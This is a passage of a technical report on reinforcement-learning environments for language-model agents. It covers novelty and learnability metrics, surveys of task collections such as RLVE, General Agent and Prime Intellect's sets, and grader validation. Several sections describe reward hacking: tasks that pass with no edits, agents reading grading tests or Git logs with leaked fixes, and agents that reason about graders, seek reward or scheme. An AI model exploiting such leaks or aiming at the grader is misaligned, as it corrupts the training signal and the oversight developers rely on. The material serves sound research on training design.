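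A developer could test how much the rubrics' incentives overlap by adapting the method in *Rubric Dropout*, which regularly compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family. The developer would train an agent on some rubrics and have both judges score its work on the others. If the training judge's scores rose on the unfamiliar rubrics while the stronger judge's did not, the agent would have learned to get higher scores from the training judge regardless of the rubric. If the gap appeared only on the rubrics used in training, the flaws would be mainly in those rubrics, and varying them would add real diversity.

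## Novelty and learnability as measures of a useful new environment

A developer with a collection of environments must decide whether each new candidate is worth adding. Research on open-endedness, the ability of a system to keep producing new and interesting things, suggests two conditions. The candidate should differ from the existing environments, which rules out another copy of the Airbnb clone. The agent should also be able to learn from it, which rules out a website whose buttons do something random on every visit.

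### An observer's predictions

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define both conditions in terms of an observer's predictions. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which could be environments. After seeing the first $t$ of them, the observer predicts artefact $T$ with an error of $\ell(t,T)$. The sequence is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

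$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes a later artefact easier to predict:

$$\forall t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A television showing random static is learnable at first, while the observer works out how often each shade appears. After that, it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching to channels with unrelated random patterns, each channel is new, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next.

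Novelty and learnability both depend on the observer. In Hughes and colleagues' example, a mouse finds a series of aircraft designs novel but can't learn from it, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing surprising in it. Of the three observers, only a human engineering student finds the series both novel and learnable.

A developer can't use this definition directly to score a single candidate environment, because it describes a whole sequence. It also uses "learnable" to mean that earlier artefacts help predict later ones, whereas people who train agents usually mean that practice in an environment would raise the agent's score there. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee coverage either. The Go program AlphaZero kept discovering new strategies by playing itself, yet researchers beat reimplementations of it with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

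### How a population of agents ranks

Enhanced POET is an algorithm that creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while training the walkers to cross them. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure a course's novelty without describing its terrain. They reasoned that a new kind of challenge changes which agents do best. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground but can step over tall stumps.

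To score a course $E$, the algorithm runs every current and archived agent on it. It clips very low and very high scores, since differences among hopeless agents or near-perfect ones say little about what they could learn. It then replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, to form a vector $v(E)$. The novelty of the course is its average distance from the five existing courses with the most similar vectors:

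$$N(E) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{E' \in \text{nearest 5}} \lVert v(E) - v(E') \rVert.$$

The same calculation works for language-model agents. In this invented example, four agents try three environments: a hotel booking site; a copy of that site with new colours, hotel names and prices; and a refund desk. The table shows success rates, with scaled ranks in brackets.

| Agent | Hotel site | Reskinned hotel site | Refund desk |
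|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (0.50) | 74% (0.50) | 30% (−0.17) |
| B | 60% (0.17) | 55% (0.17) | 20% (−0.50) |
| C | 40% (−0.17) | 37% (−0.17) | 70% (0.50) |
| D | 20% (−0.50) | 15% (−0.50) | 50% (0.17) |
| Distance from hotel site | – | 0 | 1.33 |

Every agent does slightly worse on the reskinned site, but their ranking stays the same, so the distance is zero. The refund desk's distance is close to 1.49, the maximum for four agents, which occurs when the ranking reverses completely.

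A reskin gets a distance of zero only if all the agents handle the change about equally well. A model like GLM-4.7, whose scores depended heavily on the tool-call format, could fall to the bottom of the ranking just because the format changed. A few lucky attempts could also put B ahead of A on the reskinned site, which would make the distance 0.47.

The measure also needs agents with different strengths. Later checkpoints from a single training run are better than earlier ones at most things, so the checkpoints would often rank in the same order in every environment, and the measure would then not distinguish the hotel site from the refund desk. Enhanced POET avoids this by training each walker on its own course, which tends to produce specialists.

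On simple courses, the ranking measure led to the same variety and difficulty as a measure designed by hand for that terrain, but needed 82.4% more computation. With a richer terrain generator, Enhanced POET kept creating and solving new courses for 60,000 iterations, while the original POET levelled off after about 20,000. The richer generator probably explains much of that difference, since the original generator could produce only a few types of obstacle.

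### Regret and p(1−p)

Regret is the gap between the best score anyone could get in an environment and the score the agent gets. The best possible score is rarely known, so Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated it with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, one program designs mazes and two agents try to solve them. The agent that the researchers want to train is the protagonist, $P$, and the other is the antagonist, $A$. If $U(\tau)$ is the score for attempt $\tau$, the estimate is

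$$\text{Regret} \approx \max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\big[U(\tau^P)\big],$$

the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The designer's reward is this difference. If a maze has no route to the goal, both agents score zero and the designer earns nothing. A designer whose only aim is to make the protagonist fail has no such check, and it ends up building mazes with unreachable goals.

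Several later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the agent's own predictions of its reward. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked two such estimates on 2,500 robot navigation levels. One correlated slightly with the agent's success rate, and the other was only weakly related to how much the agent could still learn. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. A score close to true regret worked well when all the levels were solvable, so the problem was with the estimates rather than with using regret.

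Rutherford and colleagues instead used a measure of learnability from earlier work:

$$\text{Learnability} = p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The first factor is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and the second is the room for improvement. The product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result. The table compares it with true regret for tasks that a perfect agent would always solve. The last column shows how often a group of eight attempts would give GRPO anything to learn from.

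| Success rate $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | True regret | Chance of both a pass and a failure in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.98 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 15% |

Regret and learnability differ most on hard tasks. A task that the agent solves 2% of the time has almost the highest possible regret, but its learnability is as low as that of a task the agent has nearly mastered.

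*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies the learnability score $p(1-p)$ to language models. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that for several training algorithms the improvement from one small update is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Low learnability therefore guarantees slow progress, but progress can also be slow when learnability is high. The bound doesn't carry over to standard GRPO, which magnifies rare successes by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Groups with no successes still provide no learning signal.

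Foster and colleagues trained small models on the most learnable mathematics questions from a pool of candidates. Final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher than with ordinary training, and the models matched ordinary training's best result in 30% to 67% of the steps. But a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning barely improved with this method, even though the researchers could still find plenty of highly learnable questions for it.

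Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, used a version of regret that needs no second agent. If a model solves a problem $s$ times in $n$ attempts, the regret is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[s \geq 1] - \frac{s}{n}.$$

The first term is 1 if the model solved the problem at least once and 0 otherwise, so a problem it never solves has zero regret. With eight attempts, a problem the model solves 2% of the time scores 0.13 on average instead of 0.98, because all eight attempts usually fail.

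One experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on dice probability problems, whose difficulty depends on settings such as the number of dice. Using regret to choose among a fixed pool of settings gave 31.2% accuracy, no better than the 31.9% from choosing at random. When the method also created new settings, mostly by making small changes to promising ones, accuracy reached 71.8%, compared with 33.3% for the best competing method. A good score is therefore of little use if the model has nothing left to learn from the pool. But the new problems were all about dice, so the result is evidence that a supply of harder tasks helps, not that different kinds of environment do.

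### RLVE and its 400 environments

In *RLVE*, which first appeared in November 2025, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) tested both more kinds of environment and rising difficulty. They built 400 environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty and another that checks the answers. Problems include sorting a list, completing a Sudoku and finding a function with a given derivative. The model must work out its answers in writing, without running code.

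To test the value of more environments, they trained models on four nested sets:

- 1 environment, multiplication
- 4 environments, adding division, sorting and a game named after Euclid
- 16 environments, adding problems such as finding the shortest path through a network
- 256 environments

Zeng and colleagues trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on each set of environments under the same settings, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 held-out environments. Larger sets consistently led to better scores for all four models, though the results are presented as curves, without the size of each gain. A shortage of problems can't explain the pattern, because the multiplication environment alone can generate as many as needed.

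The experiment used only one selection of environments at each size, so a better single environment than multiplication might have narrowed the gap. Some held-out environments also closely resemble ones that are in the set of 256 but not in the set of 16. The test includes a skyscraper puzzle, sorting with two stacks and finding a minimum spanning tree, while the set of 256 includes another skyscraper puzzle, sorting with one stack and five other spanning tree problems. Part of the gain from 16 to 256 environments may therefore come from practice on similar puzzles. The researchers didn't score environments for novelty, so we don't know whether a novelty score would have picked a better 16.

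Their method adjusts difficulty separately in each environment. Training starts at level 0, and the environment adds the next level once the model has made enough attempts at the highest current level and got at least 90% of them right. It keeps only the top four levels, similar to Zhu and colleagues' curriculum for visual agents. Once there are four levels, the model has already reached 90% on three of them. Those problems can still be useful because the model attempts each one 16 times. At a 90% success rate, 81% of these groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one failure.

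One experiment compared this adaptive method with three fixed difficulty ranges on sorting and multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the model eventually mastered every problem and stopped learning. With levels up to 20 or 100, most problems were too easy or too hard at any given time, and the model learned more slowly. In another experiment with all 256 environments, the highest level the adaptive method reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment. Training on a fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all of those levels but still gave worse results for every model.

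The largest reported gain comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, while continuing on the old problems added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours. This comparison shows that the new environments were useful, but it doesn't separate the effects of variety, adaptive difficulty and new problems. In a second comparison, both training sets were new to the model. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model, with no previous reinforcement learning for reasoning, did about 2 points better with RLVE than with a dataset of 103,000 mathematics problems.

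RLVE's environments are all the same on four of the six dimensions. They have no tools, the grader is always a program, no action changes any state, and the horizon is a single answer. The domain varies only within mathematics, algorithms and logic puzzles. The success criterion varies from puzzle to puzzle, and some graders give partial credit. For example, a list of ten numbers with nine in the right place earns $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. But every grader rewards a correct or nearly correct answer. RLVE is therefore good evidence about written reasoning but only indirect evidence about agents that use tools.

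### General Agent and its two models

In *General Agent* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that makes software for training AI models, had one model write tasks that involve tools and another attempt them. The first model, GLM-5.1, picks a domain such as a day spa, then creates a database, tools for reading and changing it, a customer's request, a sample solution and a function that checks the result. This function must reject the original database and accept the one that the sample solution produces.

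The writer then makes the task harder in four stages, producing five tiers. GPT-5-mini attempts each version 20 times, and the writer revises any version whose success rate falls outside its tier's target range, which is 80% to 100% for the first tier and 0% to 20% for the last. In the day spa, the number of tools grows from 3 to 12 and the number of database entries from 10 to 184. Across all domains, the average sample solution grows from 2.5 to 20.5 steps, so the collection varies in horizon as well as tools.

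Two rules promote diversity. The first requires the writer to pick a novel domain, but Prime Intellect describes no step that compares the choice with existing domains. More than 1,000 writers worked in parallel, which probably made it harder for each to avoid the others' ideas. The second rule, which a final check enforces, requires every domain to use at least five of nine ways to make tasks harder, such as budget limits, irrelevant tools or misspelt requests. This rule makes the tasks within a domain hard in different ways, but every domain draws on the same nine methods.

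The result is 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains with 8,159 distinct tools, 78% of which appear in only one domain. Diversity across domains was encouraged, but it was measured only by these counts, not by agents' behaviour. As with AgentScaler's domains, the counts don't show whether the tools behave differently.

Comparing two agents' published success rates gives a crude version of the ranking measure. GLM-5.1 does better than GPT-5-mini on average in every tier, so the two probably rank in the same order on most tasks. In the fourth tier of the day spa, however, GPT-5-mini succeeded in 35% of 50 attempts and GLM-5.1 in only 10%, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the tiers on either side, GLM-5.1 often booked a massage that sounded gentle without checking the pressure listed in the database. A developer looking for novelty could search the collection for more such reversals.

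The success rates also show how much difficulty depends on the agent. In the hardest tier, GPT-5-mini averages 25%, slightly above the target range, while GLM-5.1 averages 79%, with a median of 98%. Learnability is 0.19 for a task that GPT-5-mini solves 25% of the time, but only 0.02 for GLM-5.1's median task. Prime Intellect acknowledges that these tasks leave GLM-5.1 little room to improve, and plans to create harder ones and test them with a stronger model.

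In an early reinforcement learning run on the collection, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average reward rose from 30% to about 70%, but this was measured on its training tasks. Another model was trained to imitate 4,417 of GLM-5.1's attempts, then tested on outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 18.9% to 52.3% on a function-calling benchmark and from 0.6% to 12.1% on a test of longer tool use. This base model could barely use tools beforehand, so much of the gain may come from learning to call tools at all. Neither experiment compared training on 1,040 domains with training on fewer.

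### When noise and broken graders score well

Suppose a faulty grader passes half of all attempts at random. Every agent's success rate is 0.5, so the task has the highest possible learnability, 0.25, and would pass a filter for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. It would also look novel, because chance would decide the order of the agents. In the four-agent example, a random order is typically about 1.05 from the hotel site's order, not far below the refund desk's 1.33. Foster and colleagues give a similar example, a question where the model has to guess the result of a coin flip.

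A checker that wrongly rejects half of all correct solutions is a less obvious fault that can have the same effect, because an agent that always solves the task would also have a success rate of 0.5. General Agent's checks would not reliably catch this, because they only require the checker to accept one sample solution. In one task about a day spa, for example, the description gives a budget of $195, but the customer's request gives $200. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but if the checker used the lower figure, an agent that spent $198 would do what the customer asked and still fail.

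Repeating the tests with fresh attempts would expose a random order, since it would change each time. A developer could also train on the task briefly and see whether the success rate changes. Zarov and colleagues did something similar when they sampled an environment more often while the model's score on it was changing quickly. Under that rule, a coin-flip task would soon be sampled less often, but a task with a grader the agent can cheat would not, because the score would rise as the agent learned to cheat.

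## What the open environment collections contain

Outsiders can't inspect most of the environments that AI companies train on, but they can download a few large collections and count what is in them. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes a collection the company released in July 2026, which combines 23 existing sets of tasks for software, terminal and search agents. Developers can load any set with the same commands.

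Prime Intellect advertises "365,000+ environments" in the title of its July release but calls the same items tasks in the text. Most are single GitHub issues, command-line jobs or research questions. On the company's Environments Hub, a site where anyone can publish environments, a whole benchmark counts as one environment. *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* gives the Hub's total as just over 1,000. The July release would add 23 environments by the Hub's count.

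### Inside the 23 task sets

| | Software | Terminal | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sets | 11 | 4 | 8 |
| Tasks | About 198,600 | About 28,600 | About 137,600 |
| Largest set | SWE-smith, 83,519 | TMax, 14,600 | PaperSearchQA, 59,907 |
| Worlds | Code repositories, total not disclosed | A container image for each task | The open web, plus one fixed set of 100,195 documents |
| Tools | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer, except in one set |
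| Graders | Tests, with optional judge models in one set | Mostly tests | Mostly judge models, some table matching |
| Typical horizon | 33 to 48 turns in one training run | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The five largest task sets hold 70% of all the tasks. SWE-smith, built by inserting bugs into working code, holds 23%. Together with PaperSearchQA (questions about biomedical papers) and WideSeek (requests to compile tables from the web), it makes up 52%. If training drew tasks at random, the effective number of task sets at order 1 would be about 10.7.

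Eight of the 23 sets are benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp. They add variety to the list but contain only about 1% of the tasks. Two of the larger sets also include test questions, which brings the number of tasks meant for testing to about 11,000. A developer who trains on these tasks can no longer use them to measure progress.

The eight sets of search tasks are less varied than their number suggests. Seven contain only questions and a way to score the answers, and the developer supplies the search tool. A developer who runs all seven with the same web search tool has about 136,700 tasks in what Zhang, Kong and colleagues would call one environment. The eighth set, BrowseComp-Plus, has its own search tool and documents, but it takes its 830 questions from BrowseComp, so about two-thirds of BrowseComp's questions are in the collection twice.

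For software, the number of repositories would be more informative than the number of tasks, because He and colleagues found that new repositories helped more than new variants of old ones. Prime Intellect gives the number of repositories for only one set, a benchmark of 50 tasks from 12 repositories. It says it hosts about 135,000 container images and about 227,000 software and terminal tasks, so many tasks must share an image. SWE-smith probably accounts for much of the sharing, since one repository can hold many inserted bugs on separate branches.

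Several of the software sets probably also draw on the same repositories, because their creators all collected issues, commits or pull requests from public GitHub projects. Prime Intellect publishes no comparison across sets, but an outsider could make one by matching repository names and starting commits. This would find both exact duplicates and different tasks from the same project.

The collection contains almost no variety in tools unless a developer adds it. Prime Intellect splits an environment into a task set, a harness and the system that runs the containers, so the same GitHub issue can work with many harnesses, and a developer can easily vary the harness as Bai and colleagues did. But a developer who uses one harness throughout gives the agent the same tools for all 198,600 software tasks.

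Graders vary mainly by domain. Tests or similar programs score the software and terminal tasks, which make up 62% of all tasks. Judge models score at least 25% of all tasks, all of them search tasks. If an agent trained on search behaved differently from one trained on software, the cause could be the grader, the subject matter, or both. The 50-task benchmark with optional judges is the only software set where a developer could switch between tests and judges without building a new grader.

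The horizon figure comes from Prime Intellect's two-day run training the model GLM-4.5-Air on one Python set, Scale-SWE, so it is weak evidence about the other 22 sets. Some public tasks are much longer. In FrontierSWE, a benchmark of open-ended problems such as optimizing a compiler, agents work for an average of 11 hours per task and fail almost every one.

### How many tasks survive validation

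A coding task can give a useful reward only if its grader accepts a correct fix and rejects unchanged code. Prime Intellect checked this by running each task's tests twice, once with the original developers' fix and once with no changes. It retried failures up to ten times to distinguish unreliable tests from tests that always fail. Five training sets have published results:

| Task set | Before | After | Survived |
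|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego, real issues | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE, training tasks | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |
| Total | 65,973 | 34,554 | 52% |

The overall rate depends heavily on SWE-rebench-V2. Without it, 83% of the tasks survived. Most of the 56 tasks dropped from R2E-Gym had tests that depended on network access or timing. In Multi-SWE, some tasks passed with no edits at all, so an agent could have earned the reward by doing nothing. Other tasks had broken container images or expected outputs that no longer matched what the software produced. Prime Intellect doesn't say how many tasks failed for each reason.

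Validation can also reduce diversity. SWE-rebench-V2 originally covered 20 programming languages, but Prime Intellect removed whole languages whose images were broken. Prime Intellect doesn't say how many languages the remaining 6,275 tasks cover.

The advertised total includes only the tasks that passed validation from Scale-SWE, but all 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, even though developers who load that set get the smaller, validated version by default. Using the validated versions throughout would lower the total to about 336,000 and raise SWE-smith's share of the software tasks from 42% to 49%.

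The announcement also gives two different sizes for some collections. It lists SWE-smith with 83,519 tasks in one place and 88,130 in another, OpenSWE with 36,884 and 45,320, and SWE-Lego with 15,903 and 4,432. Filtering or the inclusion of synthetic tasks might explain the differences, but Prime Intellect doesn't say.

The two largest software sets, SWE-smith and OpenSWE, make up 61% of the software tasks but have no published survival rate. For TMax, the largest terminal set, Prime Intellect reports that all 14,600 containers started and set up correctly. That is weaker evidence than a check with a known solution. Search questions have no reference fix to run, so an incorrect stored answer could go unnoticed.

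Neither check detects tests that reject correct fixes, because the original fix always passes its own tests. Such tests may, for instance, require an exact error message or a specific internal function name.

The checks don't detect leaks either. R2E-Gym's original containers let agents read the grading tests, and Multi-SWE's let them read the grading scripts. Prime Intellect now withholds these files until scoring, but grading still happens in the agent's container, and the company has seen agents exploit such weaknesses in its training runs. It plans to move grading to a separate container. Until then, SWE-smith is worth checking, because its grader restores the tests from the previous commit, so they stay hidden only if the agent can't read the repository's history.

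### The MiMo tasks and their leaks

Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026, along with some of the tasks and software for training them. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder, reports about 7,000 tasks in domains including software development and cybersecurity. Another reported figure is 989 environments. Both could be right if each environment contains about seven tasks, but this is a guess without a definition of "environment". At the time of release, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed three models and no task data, so neither figure could be checked there.

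| | What reports say about the MiMo release |
|---|---|
| Tasks | About 7,000 |
| Worlds | Not stated, unless the 989 environments are worlds |
| Tool interfaces | Not stated for the public tasks; several frameworks in Xiaomi's own training |
| Graders | Automatic; tests and rubrics in Xiaomi's own training |
| Typical horizon | Not stated |
| Domains | Software development, cybersecurity and others |
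| Tasks surviving validation | Not stated |

Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's MiMo team, described the company's own training in a post that appears in IT之家's *小米直播训练MiMo-V2.6模型，罗福莉称沉寂半年钻研一件事* (2026). Luo said that one run mixed several agent frameworks and that the team had increased the computing used for grading. Each training step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, and about 2 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 80,000 tokens per attempt. The tasks were probably long on average, although a few large files can use as many tokens as dozens of short steps.

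CMLKevin and Sun (2026) write in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the public MiMo environments had leaks in their Git logs, the records of changes to a code project. Their post doesn't give a sample size or method for this figure, though it links to an analysis of reward hacking in MiMo by the evaluation company Vals AI. It's also unclear whether the figure includes tasks with no code repository. Zarov and colleagues found a similar leak in SWE-Gym, where the version history exposed the official fix.

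If the figure is right, Prime Intellect's two checks would have missed the problem, because a task with the answer in its log still fails with no changes and passes with the official fix. ClawBeat reports that Xiaomi used robust protections against reward hacking, which may have blocked access to the logs during its training. Anyone who uses the public tasks without similar protections could train an agent to look for leaked answers.

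### AgentGym-RL

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) describes a much smaller collection with a wider range of settings. It covers web navigation, answering questions with a search engine, crafting items in TextCraft, following instructions in BabyAI's grid world and running experiments in the simulated laboratory SciWorld. The researchers built it to train agents over many turns without first having them imitate successful attempts. They kept the agent, environments and learning algorithm separate, so a developer can change one without rebuilding the others.

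Prime Intellect's three domains all involve reading and writing text on a computer, and most actions are commands, edits or searches. Actions in AgentGym-RL vary more widely, from calling a search engine to moving through a grid or combining materials to craft an item. The collection therefore has more varied dynamics than you would expect from its size, although several of its worlds are simple simulations.

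When Xi and colleagues trained their larger model on either question answering or TextCraft, it barely improved on the other, so the two environments were close to distinct for that model. Prime Intellect's announcement gives no transfer results for any pair of its 23 sets, so it doesn't show whether SWE-smith and OpenSWE are nearly interchangeable as training material or quite different.

### What audits cover

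Most published checks look for broken tasks. Prime Intellect's is the largest described here. It covered about 66,000 tasks, and anyone can repeat it. Wang, Xu and colleagues reviewed AWM for a wider range of faults, but they covered only 100 environments and relied on language models, which could have made mistakes.

Audits of breadth are much rarer. One simple test is to sort each collection's environments into the eight domains in Li and colleagues' survey. Prime Intellect's collection fits mostly into two of them, code and deep research, while AgentGym-RL also includes games. This classification doesn't measure how many tasks each domain contains or how similar the tasks are.

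Another approach is to sort tasks by the occupation they resemble. Prime Intellect hasn't published such a mapping, but the sizes of its sets allow a rough one. About 62% of the tasks resemble the work of programmers and system administrators, 16% are questions about biomedical research, and 21% are general web research. There is no set for customer service, accounting or office software. A proper mapping would have to classify individual tasks, because a software issue might require knowledge of finance or medicine. It would also have to weight occupations by employment or pay to show which kinds of work are missing.

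For the July release, Prime Intellect also doesn't report searching for near-duplicates across sets, testing whether different graders make the same errors, or comparing horizons. Outsiders could do most of this work. The company keeps a record of the tasks it excluded and provides commands that repeat its checks or open a task's container, so they can test whether an excluded task was really broken. Measuring horizon would require running at least one agent on a sample from every set, and measuring transfer would require many training runs.

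### Why private mixes may look different

An outsider can verify what a public collection contains, but not how much a company used it. Xiaomi trained MiMo on 1,568 prompts per step, so the 7,000 public tasks would last for fewer than five steps if each appeared only once. According to ClawBeat, reinforcement learning for the largest model cost $2.62 million. At that rate, training would have cost almost $600,000 per step, or about $290 per million tokens. Xiaomi charges customers $0.435 per million input tokens. Training costs more than reading input, but hundreds of times more is hard to believe. Xiaomi must have repeated the public tasks many times or, more likely, used many others.

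Companies also have reasons to keep some kinds of task private. Kourabi and Patel report that most tasks for reinforcement learning have to be built from scratch and that developers have moved into areas such as healthcare and financial modelling. They also say that valuable user data helps the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models. Privacy and competition discourage companies from publishing such data. A lab that pays extra for exclusive rights to an environment is also unlikely to publish it. Public collections therefore probably contain too much work based on open-source code and too little based on business software.

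When companies publish figures for private mixes, the units may not match those of public sets. MiniMax's *post training experience and insights for agent models* reports more than 10,000 runnable pull requests and more than 140,000 tasks for its M2.1 model, or about 14 tasks per pull request. MiniMax probably created many of these tasks by reusing the same code. By task count, its software mix is about 70% as large as Prime Intellect's, but 10,000 pull requests is fewer than the number of validated tasks in Scale-SWE alone.

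Public sets provide some evidence about private training. Prime Intellect says it regularly trains or tests models on its 23 sets, and General Reasoning included SWE-Gym in its own mix. Other developers have little reason to ignore free tasks that work. But they can choose how often to sample each set, so one with 83,519 tasks could supply half of a model's training or almost none.

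## Why varied training might favour general goals

Most studies so far measure how varied training affects an agent's competence. The case that it also shapes the agent's goals rests more on theory. A high reward strengthens everything the model wrote during an attempt, including its reasoning. Suppose an agent trains in 100 environments. Sorting results by price helps in only one of them, a hotel site, but asking how the grader will check the answer might help in all 100, so training might reinforce that line of thought much more often.

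Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this argument to explain why an agent might acquire one goal that applies everywhere. That goal could be reward for the whole attempt, only the reward that follows its current action, or influence after deployment. The agent might also scheme, seeking reward only as a step towards a long-term goal. However, scheming requires extra reasoning that makes no difference during training, and Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning may fade. Instead of one goal, the agent might have many local motives that together earn as much reward. Since all of these can score equally well, something other than reward must determine which of them the agent develops, and reinforcement in many settings is one candidate.

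### The Price equation

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training spreads a trait that the grader never looks at. They treat all pairs of a prompt and a response as a population. Each pair has a trait score $x$, such as 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. A training step multiplies the probability of each pair by some weight $w$, and these weights average 1. The change in the average trait score $T$ is then

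$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(w, x) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta x],$$

which biologists know as the Price equation. The first term is selection: the trait spreads if the responses that training makes more likely tend to have it. The second covers changes in the trait score of a given response. It is zero for anything visible in the text, because a flattering response is still flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

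For example, suppose that 10% of attempts mention the grader, and that 60% of these pass, compared with 40% of the rest. If a training step makes every passing attempt 10% more likely, and failing attempts correspondingly less likely, the share that mentions the grader rises from 10% to about 10.3%. This happens whether or not mentioning the grader caused any of the passes.

In their first test, Soubki and colleagues used a simple table of probabilities, with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Reward depended on a hidden quality. Some responses also had a trait that did not affect the reward but tended to occur with high or low quality. The trait became more common when it occurred with high quality and less common when it occurred with low quality, as the equation predicted.

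They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test, probably because a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options.

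The equation supports only part of the selection argument. If the mix of environments stays fixed, the overall selection term is the average of the selection terms within each environment, so a general pattern gains more in total than a habit that helps in only one. But within the hotel site, sorting by price can grow just as fast as thinking about the grader. The general pattern grows faster there only if reinforcement in other environments also strengthens it on the hotel site. The term $w$ includes any such transfer but doesn't show it separately. Because the researchers calculate $w$ from the model before and after each step, the equation accounts for a change only once the step is over. Forecasting a change requires a separate theory of how $w$ depends on the mix of environments.

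*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motivations as high-level, environment-invariant features that sit between a model's inputs and the lower-level features that select each token. This is one reason to expect transfer, because if one such feature drives behaviour in many environments, strengthening it in one environment should strengthen it in the others.

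### What the agent can aim at when everything else varies

The selection argument implies that varying an aspect of training makes habits that depend on it less useful, so an agent can most easily learn to aim at whatever stays constant. The table applies this to each of the six dimensions, assuming that developers vary one and hold the others fixed.

| What varies | Habits that no longer work everywhere | Aims that still do |
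|---|---|---|
| Domain | Using facts about hotels or court judgments | Satisfying the shared grader |
| Tools | Relying on particular commands | Reaching the outcome that the grader checks |
| Grader type | Editing test files, or flattering a judge | Doing the task properly, or working out how each grader scores |
| Dynamics | Repeating a fixed routine | Reaching the same outcome by whatever route the rules allow |
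| Horizon | Stopping after a set number of steps | Getting the final reward, early or late |
| Success criterion | Always pursuing one outcome, such as the end of the level | Following the instructions, or finding out what earns reward |

One developer might build 1,000 domains with similar graders, while another builds three domains with 300 success criteria. The first collection resembles the earlier example of one judge for 1,000 domains. Pleasing the judge earns reward in every domain, and the agent practises it so widely that it may well pursue the same aim in the next domain. The second collection penalizes any fixed outcome, so the agent has to find out what counts as success each time. Whatever aim it learns may stay tied to its three domains, because it has not trained in any others.

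Varying the success criterion could teach the second agent either to follow instructions closely or to seek reward, depending on how reliably the instructions state what the grader rewards. If they always state the criterion accurately, following them earns as much reward as trying to guess what the grader will reward. If they sometimes leave the criterion out, or if the grader sometimes rewards the wrong thing, an agent that reasons about the grader has an advantage.

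Grader type may also limit how far a motive spreads. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that models which follow automated graders to the letter may be less literal when people judge their work, because they can tell the two kinds of grading apart. If developers removed a model's general knowledge of how automated grading works, it might become just as literal in work for people. Puria presents this as one possible outcome, not the most likely one. If it is right, training on 1,000 domains with the same kind of automated grader could produce an aim that applies across domains but not when a person is judging.

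### The model in *Physics of RL*

The toy model in *Physics of RL* makes transfer explicit. It divides attempts into two kinds, those in which the model reasons about the grading process and tries to score well, and all others. In environment $i$, the average reward is

$$R_i = p_i s_i + (1-p_i)h_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model reasons about reward. The reward-seeking skill $s_i$ is its average reward when it does, and the local skill $h_i$ is its average reward when it doesn't. Local skill consists of habits that work in that environment, or in the extreme case, a memorized list of good actions. Either skill can eventually reach a perfect score, so an agent can do well without becoming a reward-seeker.

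Training changes all three quantities. If it follows the gradient of the average reward, one way to write the changes is

$$\begin{aligned}
\tfrac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,p_i &= \alpha_p \sum_j C^p_{ij}\; p_j(1-p_j)(s_j-h_j),\\
\tfrac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,s_i &= \alpha_s \sum_j C^s_{ij}\; p_j\, s_j(1-s_j),\\
\tfrac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}\,h_i &= \alpha_h \sum_j C^h_{ij}\; (1-p_j)\, h_j(1-h_j),
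\end{aligned}$$

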